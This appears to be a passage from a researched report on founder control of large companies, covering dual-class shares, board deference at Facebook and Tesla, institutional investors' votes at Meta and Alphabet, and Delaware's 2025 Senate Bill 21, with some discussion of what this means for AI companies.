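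But three years is too short to capture the decline that Cremers and colleagues found. Dual-class technology offerings are also more concentrated in recent years than single-class ones, so the averages partly compare different periods. Returns depend on the starting price too. If investors fear that a founder will abuse control, they pay less for the shares, and those shares earn more if the abuse never happens. High returns can therefore reflect a discount for that risk, as well as a founder who did better than investors expected.

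### Do founders with extra votes stay longer?

Some economists think dual-class stock could make a founder easier to replace. Adams and Ferreira describe a model in which a more capable manager wants to take over. Under one vote per share, the newcomer has to buy a large block of the founder's stock, and the founder, who knows more about its value, may demand too high a price. If the founder can transfer votes without selling the stock, the founder keeps the stock and profits from the better management. In the simplest version, founders care only about the value of their shares, an assumption Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt.

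Adams and Ferreira found little difference in practice between how long chief executives last at dual-class and single-class companies. Among 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, the chief executive at the time of listing could expect to serve 6.2 of the next ten years at a dual-class company and 6.5 at a single-class one. For founders, the difference was about seven weeks. They also describe a smaller study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), which compared 79 dual-class companies backed by venture capital with similar single-class companies. Chief executives lasted a median of 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers explained the whole gap, since buyers acquired 32 percent of the single-class companies and 16 percent of the dual-class ones, while other departures were about equally common.

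Adams and Ferreira read this as evidence that extra votes do not entrench chief executives. That seems too generous, because takeovers are an ordinary check on managers, and chief executives at the dual-class companies faced fewer of them. The averages also include many chief executives unlike Zuckerberg. Field and Lowry (2022) found that the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60 percent of the dual-class offerings they studied. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive 11 years after a dual-class listing.

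### Harm outside the company

Share prices do not measure harm to people outside the company, except where the company expects to pay for it through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) considers those wider effects, but most research on founder control concerns shareholders and therefore bears only partly on AI.

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early. The release carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders' expected loss from an accident is $10 billion, which is less than the $20 billion gain, so the release raises the value of their shares. The expected loss to everyone else is $50 billion. A founder who owned every share, and so had no conflict with other shareholders, would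 still expect to profit from the release.

Founder control could make that decision better or worse. A founder who cares about safety can refuse a profitable release without fearing a takeover, while one who dismisses the danger can overrule everyone who wants to wait. The rise in patents is ambiguous here too, because a founder's extra effort might produce a safer model or speed up a dangerous one.

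## Why do boards so rarely stand up to a controlling founder?

Supervoting shares leave the board's legal powers intact. Directors can still refuse a founder's plan or dismiss the founder as chief executive, but at founder-led companies they rarely do. Private messages and sworn testimony made public through lawsuits involving Facebook (now Meta) and Tesla help explain why.

### How a founder comes to dominate a board

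Suppose the founder of Ostrander Kilns holds 60 percent of the votes, and a director called Reyes thinks the founder's planned factory is a mistake. The founder can leave Reyes off the next ballot or, unless the directors have staggered terms, remove Reyes at once. Reyes could lose the seat by objecting and still not stop the factory, because the founder would pick a replacement who supports it.

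A founder can also reward directors who cooperate. In *Beyond Beholden*, Lin (2019) argues that directors have a good deal to gain from getting along with a controlling shareholder, and that the usual account of captive boards, which stresses past favours and fear of retaliation, is therefore incomplete. Controlling shareholders also give "independent" directors senior jobs and board seats at other firms they control. A controller with many companies has more of these positions to give, so by that measure Elon Musk can offer a director more than Mark Zuckerberg can.

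Because the founder's staff write the board papers, a director might see a sales forecast for a factory but never the memo in which an engineer doubts it. Directors can hire their own advisers, but managers who answer to the founder often help choose them, and the advisers still need the company's data.

Many directors are the founder's friends or business partners. A venture capitalist on the board may hope to invest in the founder's next company, and opposing the founder now would put that at risk.

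Even a director with no such ties may believe that the company can't do without its founder. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, the trial ruling on Musk's pay at Tesla, McCormick (2024) borrows the term "Superstar CEO" from legal scholars for a chief executive whom directors, investors and markets believe to be uniquely valuable. Directors who believe this, rightly or wrongly, doubt their own judgement and come to see self-dealing as something they must accept to keep the founder. Staff and investors can hold the same belief, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

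### Directors chosen by outside shareholders

Standard tests of director independence check for financial ties and friendships with the controller. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) argues that these tests overlook directors' most important tie to the controller, whose votes they normally need to win and keep their seats. A director with no such financial ties or friendships can pass every test and still have little reason to protect public investors.

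Bebchuk and Hamdani propose letting public investors elect some directors, or at least giving them a strong say in whether those directors stay. These "enhanced-independence" directors would vet decisions where the controller's interests conflict with those of other shareholders. The founder would keep control of strategy, which makes the idea easier to reconcile with the case for founder control. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) have since built on the proposal.

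Suppose outside shareholders elect two of Ostrander's five directors. The founder's three directors can outvote them, so the two can restrain the founder only if their separate consent is required for deals in which the founder has a conflict of interest, such as renting the founder's warehouse at an inflated price. Even then, they could not veto the sale of a new kiln that might burn down customers' studios, because the founder has no conflict of interest in that decision. They would hear about the kiln and could ask questions, but they would owe their seats to shareholders who profit from its sale.

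### Facebook's plan for non-voting shares

In 2010 Zuckerberg pledged to give away most of his wealth. Facebook's lawyers later warned him that selling more than $3 billion to $4 billion of stock could endanger his voting majority, according to the United Food and Commercial Workers Union's *Corrected Appellant's Opening Brief* (2021), which gives one side's account. At the time he held more than 60 percent of the votes and less than 17 percent of the stock. In August 2015 his counsel proposed that Facebook create non-voting shares, as Google had.

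According to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg was coached through board negotiations*, every shareholder would receive two non-voting shares for each share they owned. Zuckerberg could then sell two-thirds of his holding, cutting his stake to less than 6 percent, without losing any votes.

Facebook's board appointed three directors to negotiate with Zuckerberg. Susan Desmond-Hellmann, who ran the Gates Foundation, chaired this special committee. The other members were Erskine Bowles and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to the union's brief, Facebook's managers chose the committee's lawyers, and Zuckerberg had given money to a university that Desmond-Hellmann used to lead.

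Andreessen had been Zuckerberg's mentor for years. Court filings reported in Financial Advisor's *Facebook Investors Criticize Andreessen for Conflict of Interest* showed that he told Zuckerberg about the committee's progress and concerns. He warned Zuckerberg what the committee would ask on a conference call and, during the call, texted him about which arguments weren't working. Most of the texts were about how to talk to the committee's other two members. After the committee approved the plan in April 2016, Andreessen wrote that "the cat's in the bag and the bag's in the river". Zuckerberg asked whether this meant the cat was dead, and Andreessen replied, "Mission accomplished." Facebook told Business Insider it was confident the committee's process was thorough and fair.

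Fortune reported that the plan would have let Zuckerberg keep control even while he spent two years in a government job. Outside shareholders voted against it by about three to one, according to the union's brief, but Zuckerberg's own votes were enough to pass it.

Shareholders had already sued, and in September 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Facebook dropped the plan. He said the share price had risen enough that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control for at least 20 years without the plan. Facebook had spent $21.8 million on its defence and paid another $68.7 million in the settlement, according to Goodwin's *United Food's “New” Delaware Demand Futility Test* (2021).

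A union pension fund then brought a derivative suit to make the directors repay that money. In Delaware a shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because too few directors could consider the request impartially. The trial judge was willing to assume that Andreessen had kept the committee from working properly and that the plan would probably have failed a fairness review. But the fund had to disqualify five of Facebook's nine directors and managed only three: Zuckerberg, Andreessen and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. Facebook's charter excused the others from damages for mere carelessness, so they had little to fear from a suit. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the suit's dismissal in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2021).

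The board approved the plan, but the threat of a trial later stopped it. Andreessen kept his board seat. Facebook paid the costs, so the shareholders who had voted against the plan indirectly paid too.

### Tesla's 2018 pay award

Tesla has no supervoting shares, and Musk owned only 21.9 percent of its stock when the board approved his pay award in January 2018. The award came in 12 parts, each an option to buy shares equal to 1 percent of the company. Each part vested when Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion, up to $650 billion, and the company met a target for revenue or profit. The award could be worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median package at comparable companies.

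Six Tesla directors had approved Musk's pay award. A shareholder sued, and in 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled that Musk had controlled Tesla at least for this transaction. She therefore applied the entire fairness standard, which the directors failed to meet.

| Director | Ties that McCormick described |
|---|---|
| Antonio Gracias | Close friend who holidayed with Musk's family; over $1 billion in Musk's companies |
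| Ira Ehrenpreis | Chair of the pay committee; knew Musk for 15 years; at least $75 million in his other companies |
| Robyn Denholm | Later made $280 million from some of her director's options, which she called "life-changing" |
| Brad Buss | Owed about 44 percent of his wealth to Musk's companies |
| James Murdoch | Friend who holidayed with Musk's family |
| Linda Johnson Rice | None |

Musk proposed the terms himself in a phone call with Ehrenpreis in April 2017. McCormick found that the directors never seriously considered an award of any other size until Musk changed his request that November. The new request was larger than he had intended, so he lowered it, which he described at trial as "me negotiating against myself". Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Tesla's top lawyer, Todd Maron, handled much of the process. He reported to Musk and had once been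 his divorce lawyer.

A consultant asked in a presentation whether Musk needed more pay, given how much he would gain from the shares he already owned. McCormick found no evidence that any director discussed the question. No one asked Musk to commit a set amount of time to Tesla either, though he was also running SpaceX. Maron said that asking "would have been like saying goodbye to Elon". Musk testified that he would have stayed even if shareholders had rejected the award.

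Shareholders other than Musk and his brother had approved the pay package with 73 percent of the votes cast. McCormick gave that vote little legal weight because Tesla had wrongly described key directors as independent and had left out details of the process, such as the April phone call. Tesla also had not told shareholders that in December 2017 it had forecast meeting 11 of the 16 revenue and profit targets by 2020.

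Musk's votes explain only part of this. McCormick estimated that he would win an ordinary shareholder vote if about a third of the other shares were voted with him, so he was hard to beat but far from certain to win. He had more power inside the company, where he hired and fired senior staff and approved every financial plan. After a 2018 settlement with the stock market regulator required Tesla to vet some of his tweets, he decided which ones to submit and how long to wait for an answer. Ties to Musk can't explain why Johnson Rice approved the award, because she had none.

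### The award restored

After losing in court, Tesla asked its shareholders to approve the same award again. The board set up a two-member special committee to consider this and a move to Texas, but one member stepped down over doubts about his independence, leaving Kathleen Wilson-Thompson as its only member. She recommended both. In June 2024 the award won 72 percent support, this time from shareholders who had received a copy of McCormick's ruling, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025). McCormick still refused to let a vote held after the trial undo her judgment, and she found the new disclosures misleading as well.

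The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). It held that a court can cancel a bargain only if it can put both sides back where they started, and nobody could give Musk back six years of work. McCormick had reasoned that the gains on his existing shares were reward enough, but the justices replied that those shares were not payment for this work. By the end, the plaintiff was asking for no other remedy and so received $1. The options are now worth more than $100 billion, according to Cromer's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla Incentive Package*.

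The justices had "varying views" on whether the directors had done wrong and left that question open, so McCormick's findings about the board still stand as a description of what happened. Delaware's legislature had meanwhile changed the law, largely in response to her ruling, according to Bell, Kristy and colleagues in *Open for Business*.

The outcome depended on how long the case took. The shareholder sued less than three months after the 2018 vote, but the trial did not begin until November 2022, by which time Musk had met nearly all the targets. Under the justices' reasoning, the longer a suit takes while an executive is working to meet the targets, the harder it becomes to cancel the pay award.

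In November 2025, a month before the justices ruled, Tesla's shareholders approved a new award worth up to about $1 trillion. Denholm, by then the board's chair, had warned them that Musk might leave if they rejected it. The directors had also feared losing him in 2018, when he had no plan to leave, but by 2025 he was saying openly that he wanted more secure control before building Tesla's robots.

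### The privacy suit against Meta's directors

Facebook promised American regulators in 2012 that it would get users' permission before sharing their data. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and the following year Facebook paid a $5 billion fine. Shareholders accused the directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026), shareholders also alleged that the board had agreed to such a large fine to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. If so, the directors spent the company's money to benefit the founder who controlled it.

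The shareholders sought at least $7 billion. The trial began in July 2025 and ended in a settlement after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg took the stand. The defendants agreed to $190 million, which their insurers paid to Meta. Lawyers' fees and expenses took about $58 million of that, according to Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy*. The remainder was less than 3 percent of the fine Meta had paid.

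Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Meta also agreed to tighten its privacy monitoring, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors. Verus adds that new conflict-of-interest policies take some board-level decisions away from Zuckerberg. These changes could bring bad news to the board sooner, but Zuckerberg still elects the directors who would have to act on it. No court ruled on whether the old board had failed in its duty.

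### Do boards defer because the founder performs?

The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Tesla's appeal, says that Musk earned his award. He did meet every target, and the award is easier to defend than its size suggests. In a simplified all-or-nothing version, Musk gets $55.8 billion if Tesla's value rises by $600 billion and nothing otherwise. If that rise had a 10 percent chance without the award, the award would have to raise the chance to just over 11 percent for shareholders to break even.

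But Musk's existing shares would already have gained about $131 billion from the same rise. The consultant's slide included the question of whether another $55.8 billion would change his behaviour, but the directors skipped it. Good results may justify generous pay, but they don't explain why a board would avoid finding out whether the pay was necessary.

Facebook was also doing very well in 2016, but its outside shareholders opposed Zuckerberg's plan, while Tesla's backed Musk's award. Both boards approved what their leader wanted. If directors were deferring to a successful leader only on their shareholders' behalf, the Facebook committee should have been much harder to persuade.

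### When founders have had to leave

Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017, after months of scandal over harassment and the company's culture. Five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, had demanded in a letter that he leave. Together they had about 40 percent of the votes, while Kalanick had about 16 percent and needed allies to keep control. Uber was also losing billions of dollars and would need more money from investors like these.

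Adam Neumann was in a stronger position at the office-rental company WeWork, where his supervoting shares gave him a majority of the votes. When WeWork published its plans to list on the stock market in August 2019, investors balked at its losses, his personal dealings with the company and his control. WeWork was running out of cash and had been counting on the listing to raise more. Neumann stepped down in September and gave up his voting majority. In October, WeWork's largest investor, SoftBank, agreed to a rescue that offered him a package worth up to $1.7 billion.

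Directors of the broadcaster CBS tried to resist a controlling shareholder who did not need their money. In May 2018 they voted to issue new voting shares that would have cut the Redstone family's holding company from about 80 percent of the votes to well below half. But the family had already used its votes to rewrite the bylaws to block the plan. CBS dropped the plan that September, and several directors left.

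Uber and WeWork were private companies that needed cash from a few investors who had come to want a change of leadership. Neumann had a voting majority that could keep him in office, but he still couldn't force anyone to fund WeWork. Zuckerberg is much less exposed to this pressure because he holds a voting majority on his own and Meta makes large profits.

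## Why do big investors go along with founder control at Meta and Alphabet?

Most outside investors at Meta and Alphabet vote against founder control when they get the chance. They keep their shares anyway, many because they run funds that must own whatever is in a stock index. They cannot win a vote without the founders' support, so their main source of pressure is money, which Meta now needs in large amounts to pay for AI.

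### How outsiders vote

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a shareholder proposal for the board to move to one vote per share lost by about 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Another proposal, for a yearly advisory vote on executives' pay, lost by about 3.62 billion to 1.35 billion. Meta's next scheduled pay vote is in 2028, according to PRI's *Annual Vote Regarding Executive Pay at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

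Meta does not publish results by class of share, but the board opposed both proposals and Mark Zuckerberg presumably did too. The newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, subtracts his 3,418,879,127 votes from the votes against. If *F* is the fraction of votes cast for a proposal and *z* is the founder's fraction of all votes cast, then

outside support = *F* / (1 − *z*)

Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of all Meta's votes, but he cast 69 percent of the votes counted on the proposal to give each share one vote, because many other shareholders did not vote. The 26.5 percent of votes in favor therefore made up 85 percent of the votes cast by other shareholders.

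On a stricter count that includes abstentions and 213 million "broker non-votes", outside support was 74 percent for equal votes and 76 percent for annual pay votes. Broker non-votes come from shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions. Brokers may vote those shares on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, but not on proposals like these. Even counting the votes of shareholders who took no part, outside support for equal votes was about 60 percent.

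Supporters of equal voting cite higher figures for earlier years. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reports support from 88 percent of outside shareholders in 2025, and the PRI entry for the previous year's proposal reports 84 percent in 2024. These figures appear to leave out broker non-votes. They are also sensitive to turnout. The reported result in 2025 was 25.79 percent, which implies 86 percent outside support if Zuckerberg cast 70 percent of the votes and 89 percent if he cast 71 percent. The apparent drop from 88 to 85 percent in 2026 may therefore not reflect any change in shareholders' views.

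Alphabet's shareholders voted on a similar proposal in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings, assumes that holders of ten-vote shares cast all their votes with the board.

| Vote in 2026 | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Reported support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: one vote per share | 1,313 | 3,648 | 26.5% | 85.2% |
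| Meta: annual vote on pay | 1,347 | 3,616 | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet: approval of executives' pay | 9,989 | 2,334 | 80.8% | 40.7% |

The 95.9 percent is probably too high. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have 52.7 percent of Alphabet's votes, and other holders of ten-vote shares have another 6 percent. Excluding only the founders' votes puts support at 79 percent. Either way, a large majority of outsiders wanted equal votes, but this did not change the outcome. Reported support was 30.7 percent in 2023, based on the counts in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders*, and has barely moved since.

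Outside shareholders gave more support to Meta's directors. By corpgov's calculation, Zuckerberg won 79 percent of their votes for his board seat. Marc Andreessen, who had coached him through the 2016 negotiations over non-voting shares, won 87 percent. Only John Elkann, who missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings in 2025, won less than half.

Outside shareholders also gave limited support to proposals on AI. At Meta, a third of outside votes supported a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI, and a fifth supported a data-protection assessment of its chatbots. At Alphabet, an estimated 11.5 percent of outside votes supported writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. Equal voting would probably have secured annual votes on executive pay at Meta, but none of these AI measures.

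### Why they own the shares anyway

An index fund copies a published list of stocks, such as the S&P 500, and usually holds each in proportion to its market value. Its manager cannot sell Meta in protest while Meta remains on the list. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, made this point about index funds in his 2018 letter to chief executives. He wrote that BlackRock would instead rely on voting and discussions with companies.

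Index providers could exclude founder-controlled companies, and for a while S&P excluded new ones. In 2017, after Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, S&P barred companies with more than one share class from joining its main American indexes. Alphabet and Facebook were already members and stayed. The rule does not seem to have discouraged founders from using dual-class stock, since a third of the companies that listed in 2021 had it, by Jay Ritter's count. S&P dropped the rule in 2023. Index providers changed their entry rules again for the very large stock offerings of 2026.

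BlackRock opposed using indexes in this way. It says it prefers one vote per share, but in 2018 it argued that policymakers should set the standards for voting rights. It believes index providers should give investors the whole market. This is a reasonable position for a firm whose clients have asked for the whole market, but it leaves the problem to legislators and stock exchanges, which have mostly allowed dual-class listings.

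Index managers also gain little from opposing founders. Suppose a manager holds 7 percent of a $1.5 trillion company for its clients and charges them 0.05 percent a year. If better governance raises the company's value by 1 percent, the clients gain $1.05 billion, but the manager's fees rise by only $525,000 a year. Rival funds that track the same index gain just as much without doing the work. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst make this argument in their 2019 article *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, and add that index managers fear a political backlash if they appear too powerful. Many managers also sell retirement plans to the companies whose shares they vote.

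Regulation gives big investors another reason not to challenge management. Under guidance that Securities and Exchange Commission staff issued in February 2025, an investor with more than 5 percent of a company's voting shares may lose the right to use a simpler disclosure form if it pressures management, for instance by making its votes for directors depend on a change in governance. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

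Asset managers can reply that they do vote against founder control, and Alphabet's results support them. BlackRock had 2.5 percent of the company's votes, or about 355 million. If the holders of all the ten-vote shares opposed the proposal for equal voting, everyone else cast only about 145 million votes against it, so BlackRock can't have opposed it with more than about two-fifths of its votes.

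Critics answer that a manager risks nothing by supporting a proposal that is certain to lose, while voting against directors would at least embarrass them. Brewin, a British wealth manager, voted for equal voting rights at Alphabet and against adding 200 million non-voting shares to the staff stock plan, but it also supported long-serving directors. The criticism is fair, but opposing directors would not remove anyone at Meta or Alphabet, where the founders' votes elect the whole board. Index managers' reluctance to oppose directors matters more at companies without a controlling founder, where their votes can decide who sits on the board.

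Investors who pick their own stocks can sell if they dislike the voting structure. Many stay because the shares have done well, and because a fund manager who avoids two of the largest companies in the market will trail the index badly if their shares rise. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022 but almost tripled in 2023. Alphabet's profit rose 32 percent to $132 billion in 2025, and the company spent $46 billion buying back its own shares.

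### Can investors restrain Zuckerberg's spending?

Meta's investors have twice objected strongly to Zuckerberg's spending. In 2022 they objected mainly to the metaverse, his plan for shared virtual worlds. That October Altimeter, an investment firm that held Meta shares, published a letter asking him to cut staff costs by at least 20 percent, reduce capital spending and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Days later Meta forecast higher costs, and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day.

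Zuckerberg made some concessions. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs over the following months, and its capital spending fell in 2023. But he did not give up the metaverse, the project he cared about most. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost about $14 billion in 2022, $16 billion in 2023 and $19 billion in 2025. In May 2026, according to Barchart, he expected a similar loss for the year and gradual reductions after that. Investors could not outvote him, but the low share price gave him reasons to save money because he owned a lot of stock and Meta used shares to pay its staff.

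The second objection was to AI spending. Meta's shares fell in October 2025, wiping out $214 billion of market value, according to PRI. This time Zuckerberg did not retreat. Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, and by October 2026 the company was forecasting $135 billion to $140 billion for the year, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). Investors may have found this easier to accept because Meta's competitors were also spending more, with Alphabet's capital spending rising 74 percent in 2025.

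AI spending has also made Meta more dependent on outside money. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.1 billion more than its operations brought in, compared with a surplus of $10.6 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. It had not bought back any shares for four quarters. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) describes a need for far more capital. A need for cash helped investors force out the leaders of Uber and WeWork, so Meta's fundraising is a good test of whether investors can win any concessions from Zuckerberg.

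### What votes come with $95 billion of new stock?

On October 26, 2026, Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling stock, its first new issue since 2013, according to Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*. The plan has three parts:

- $22.5 billion of Class A stock, which carries one vote a share.
- $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, as TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026) reported. Such stock turns into ordinary shares on a set date and normally has no general vote before then.
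- Up to about $60 billion of a new Class C stock, which carries no votes. Meta had not agreed terms for these sales and did not expect them to begin before 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026).

Nearly two-thirds of the money would therefore buy no votes. Even if all the preferred stock became Class A, the other $35 billion would add only about 1 percent to the total number of votes.

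Meta could raise the whole $95 billion by selling Class A stock, without using non-voting shares, and Zuckerberg would keep his majority. He would lose it only after the company had issued about 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, which Gerut reports would have raised roughly $700 billion. That implies a price of about $575 a share, at which raising the $95 billion would cut his share of the votes from 60.6 percent to about 59 percent. Non-voting stock would matter more if Meta had to raise several hundred billion dollars and kept paying its staff in shares without buying any back.

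The new class also helps Zuckerberg personally. He wanted to fund his philanthropy, keep control and prepare for a wealth tax that Californians would vote on that November. He told directors he might leave the state. Under the plan, every shareholder receives one Class C share for each share they own. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his Class C shares freely. Those shares would be worth roughly $20 billion at the October price, and selling them would cut his economic stake by a tenth without reducing his voting power. A stapling clause like the one at Google ties the rest to his voting shares.

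These terms are much tighter than those of the plan Zuckerberg dropped in 2017, which would have let him sell two-thirds of his holding without losing any votes. A committee of three directors, Tony Xu, Robert Kimmitt and Charles Songhurst, negotiated with him for months and at one point discussed resigning. *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) reports that he must also stay for eight years. Investors who worry about losing him may welcome that condition, but it doesn't help those who want the power to replace him.

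Outside shareholders had no say in the change, because companies through which Zuckerberg holds 56.1 percent of the votes approved it in writing on October 20. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) notified the other shareholders that there would be no meeting. Investors can still refuse to buy the Class C shares or insist on a lower price. But Meta could respond by selling more Class A shares, and index funds would probably have to buy some Class C shares if the main indexes included them, as they include Alphabet's non-voting stock. A boycott would therefore have to be very broad to change Meta's governance.

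Some union pension funds and other investors have instead sued in Delaware to stop the plan, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* reported that the court agreed to hear their request for an injunction in early January, before the plan was due to take effect on January 19, 2027. Scott (2026), in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta (NASDAQ*, later reported that a trial in April would decide whether Meta could go ahead.

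The shareholders have a recent precedent from the same court, which blocked a plan to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet services company (Law360, *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*). The court found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove a special committee had acted to appease the founders. Meta can respond that its own committee bargained hard. The plaintiffs can cite Xu's friendship with Zuckerberg, which Xu disclosed but said would not affect his judgement.

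## How have Delaware, Texas and Nevada changed the law on controlling shareholders?

Meta is incorporated in Delaware, so the lawsuit challenging its non-voting shares depends partly on Senate Bill 21, which Delaware passed in March 2025. The law made it much easier for controlling shareholders to do business with the companies they control. Texas and Nevada passed their own laws within ten weeks. All three states were competing for companies, which can choose where to incorporate.

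### Why companies can choose their law

A company can make all its products in Ohio and still be a Delaware company if Delaware issued its charter. American courts generally settle disputes among a company's shareholders, directors and officers under the law of the state that chartered it. That state's law mostly applies even when someone brings a derivative suit in Texas on behalf of an out-of-state company, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

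A company chooses the state where it incorporates and can move to another later. The board and a majority of the shareholder vote must usually approve the move, so a founder with a voting majority can decide the shareholder vote alone.

States want companies to incorporate with them because companies pay taxes and fees to the state where they are incorporated, even if they operate elsewhere. Most large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware. According to a speaker cited in the Nevada Judiciary's *Agenda and Meeting Materials* (2026), these payments make up a significant portion of Delaware's budget.

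### Two approvals under the old rule

In 1983 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a deal in which a parent company bought out a subsidiary's minority shareholders without any real bargaining. It held that anyone who stands on both sides of a deal must prove its entire fairness, with no "safe harbor" from that requirement.

Lawyers responded by trying to imitate a deal between strangers. The company could have a committee of independent directors bargain with the controller, or ask the other shareholders to vote. For about thirty years, either step only shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff, who had to show the deal was unfair. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court called this "small consolation" for defendants. Fairness depends on detailed facts, so judges could rarely dismiss a case early, and defendants faced years of expensive litigation.

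In 2014, in a case known as MFW, the court let controllers buying out a company qualify for the lenient business judgment rule. The controller had to make the deal conditional on approval by both a committee of directors and the other shareholders. The committee had to be independent, free to choose its advisers and reject the deal, and careful in negotiating the price. The shareholders' vote had to be informed and free of coercion. A controller who met these conditions could get a suit dismissed at the outset.

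MFW was about buyouts, and lawyers disagreed about whether other conflicted deals also needed both approvals. The court settled this in April 2024 in a case about the dating company Match Group. O'Connor, Regner and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Entire Fairness Applicable to All Conflicted Controller Transactions* that the dispute arose from a 2019 agreement to separate Match from IAC, its majority owner. The court required both approvals for any deal in which a controller stands on both sides and receives a special benefit, and it required every member of the committee to be independent.

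These rules applied only to controlling shareholders. Anyone with more than half the votes was presumed to be one, and a smaller shareholder could qualify by actually controlling the company or a particular deal. The Delaware Supreme Court described the test for actual control as hard to meet, though a lower court found that Elon Musk met it at Tesla with 21.9 percent of the stock.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

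The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) became law on March 25, 2025, after passing the state Senate 20–0 and the House 32–7.

Its main change is that one approval now suffices for most deals. If either a committee or the outside shareholders approve a controller's deal in the required way, a court can't block it or award damages for a breach of fiduciary duty. A controller still needs both approvals to take the company private by buying out the other shareholders. A controller who gets neither approval can still defend the deal by proving that it was fair.

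The approvals also became easier to obtain. The board must decide that every committee member is disinterested, but if a court later disagrees about some of them, the approval stands as long as a majority of the disinterested members supported it. In a shareholder vote, only the votes cast count. If outsiders hold 400 votes and cast 150, 76 in favor are enough.

To count as a controlling shareholder, a person must now have more than half the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes plus managerial authority that together give the same power as a majority. Under this definition, Musk's 21.9 percent would not have made him Tesla's controller. At Alphabet, neither Larry Page nor Sergey Brin has a third of the votes, so neither would qualify alone. Together they have a majority, but the law treats them as a control group only if an agreement, arrangement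 or understanding makes them one. Two founders who usually vote the same way might therefore escape the rules for controllers. Mark Zuckerberg is subject to those rules because he has a majority of the votes at Meta.

Some law professors think judges can still apply the Match ruling to people who control a company in practice but fall outside the new definition. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls that claim "jaw-dropping". The bill's text goes against their view, because it says that nobody counts as a controlling shareholder without meeting the new criteria. Its official synopsis adds that other shareholders owe no fiduciary duties.

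The law also presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board finds that the director is independent of both the company and the controller under the stock exchange's rules. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The controller's role in nominating or electing the director is not enough by itself. Bebchuk and Hamdani had argued that a director's most important tie to the controller is dependence on the controller's votes.

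Plaintiffs usually look for such facts in company records, which shareholders can inspect before they sue. Senate Bill 21 limits inspection mainly to formal documents such as board minutes, papers prepared for the board, financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. To see other records, such as emails, a shareholder must generally show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are essential. A court can allow wider inspection if the company has no minutes.

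A plaintiff can still demand private messages once a suit survives an early motion to dismiss, but may need those messages to survive the motion. For example, Marc Andreessen's texts to Zuckerberg during the 2016 share negotiations would probably not have appeared in Facebook's board minutes.

### One deal under both sets of rules

Suppose the founder of a company called Ostrander holds 60 percent of its votes and 10 percent of its stock, and also owns a clay pit worth $40 million. Ostrander buys the pit for $50 million, so it overpays the founder by $10 million. As a shareholder, the founder bears $1 million of that loss, and the other shareholders bear $9 million.

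| Who approved the purchase? | After Match (2024) | Under Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
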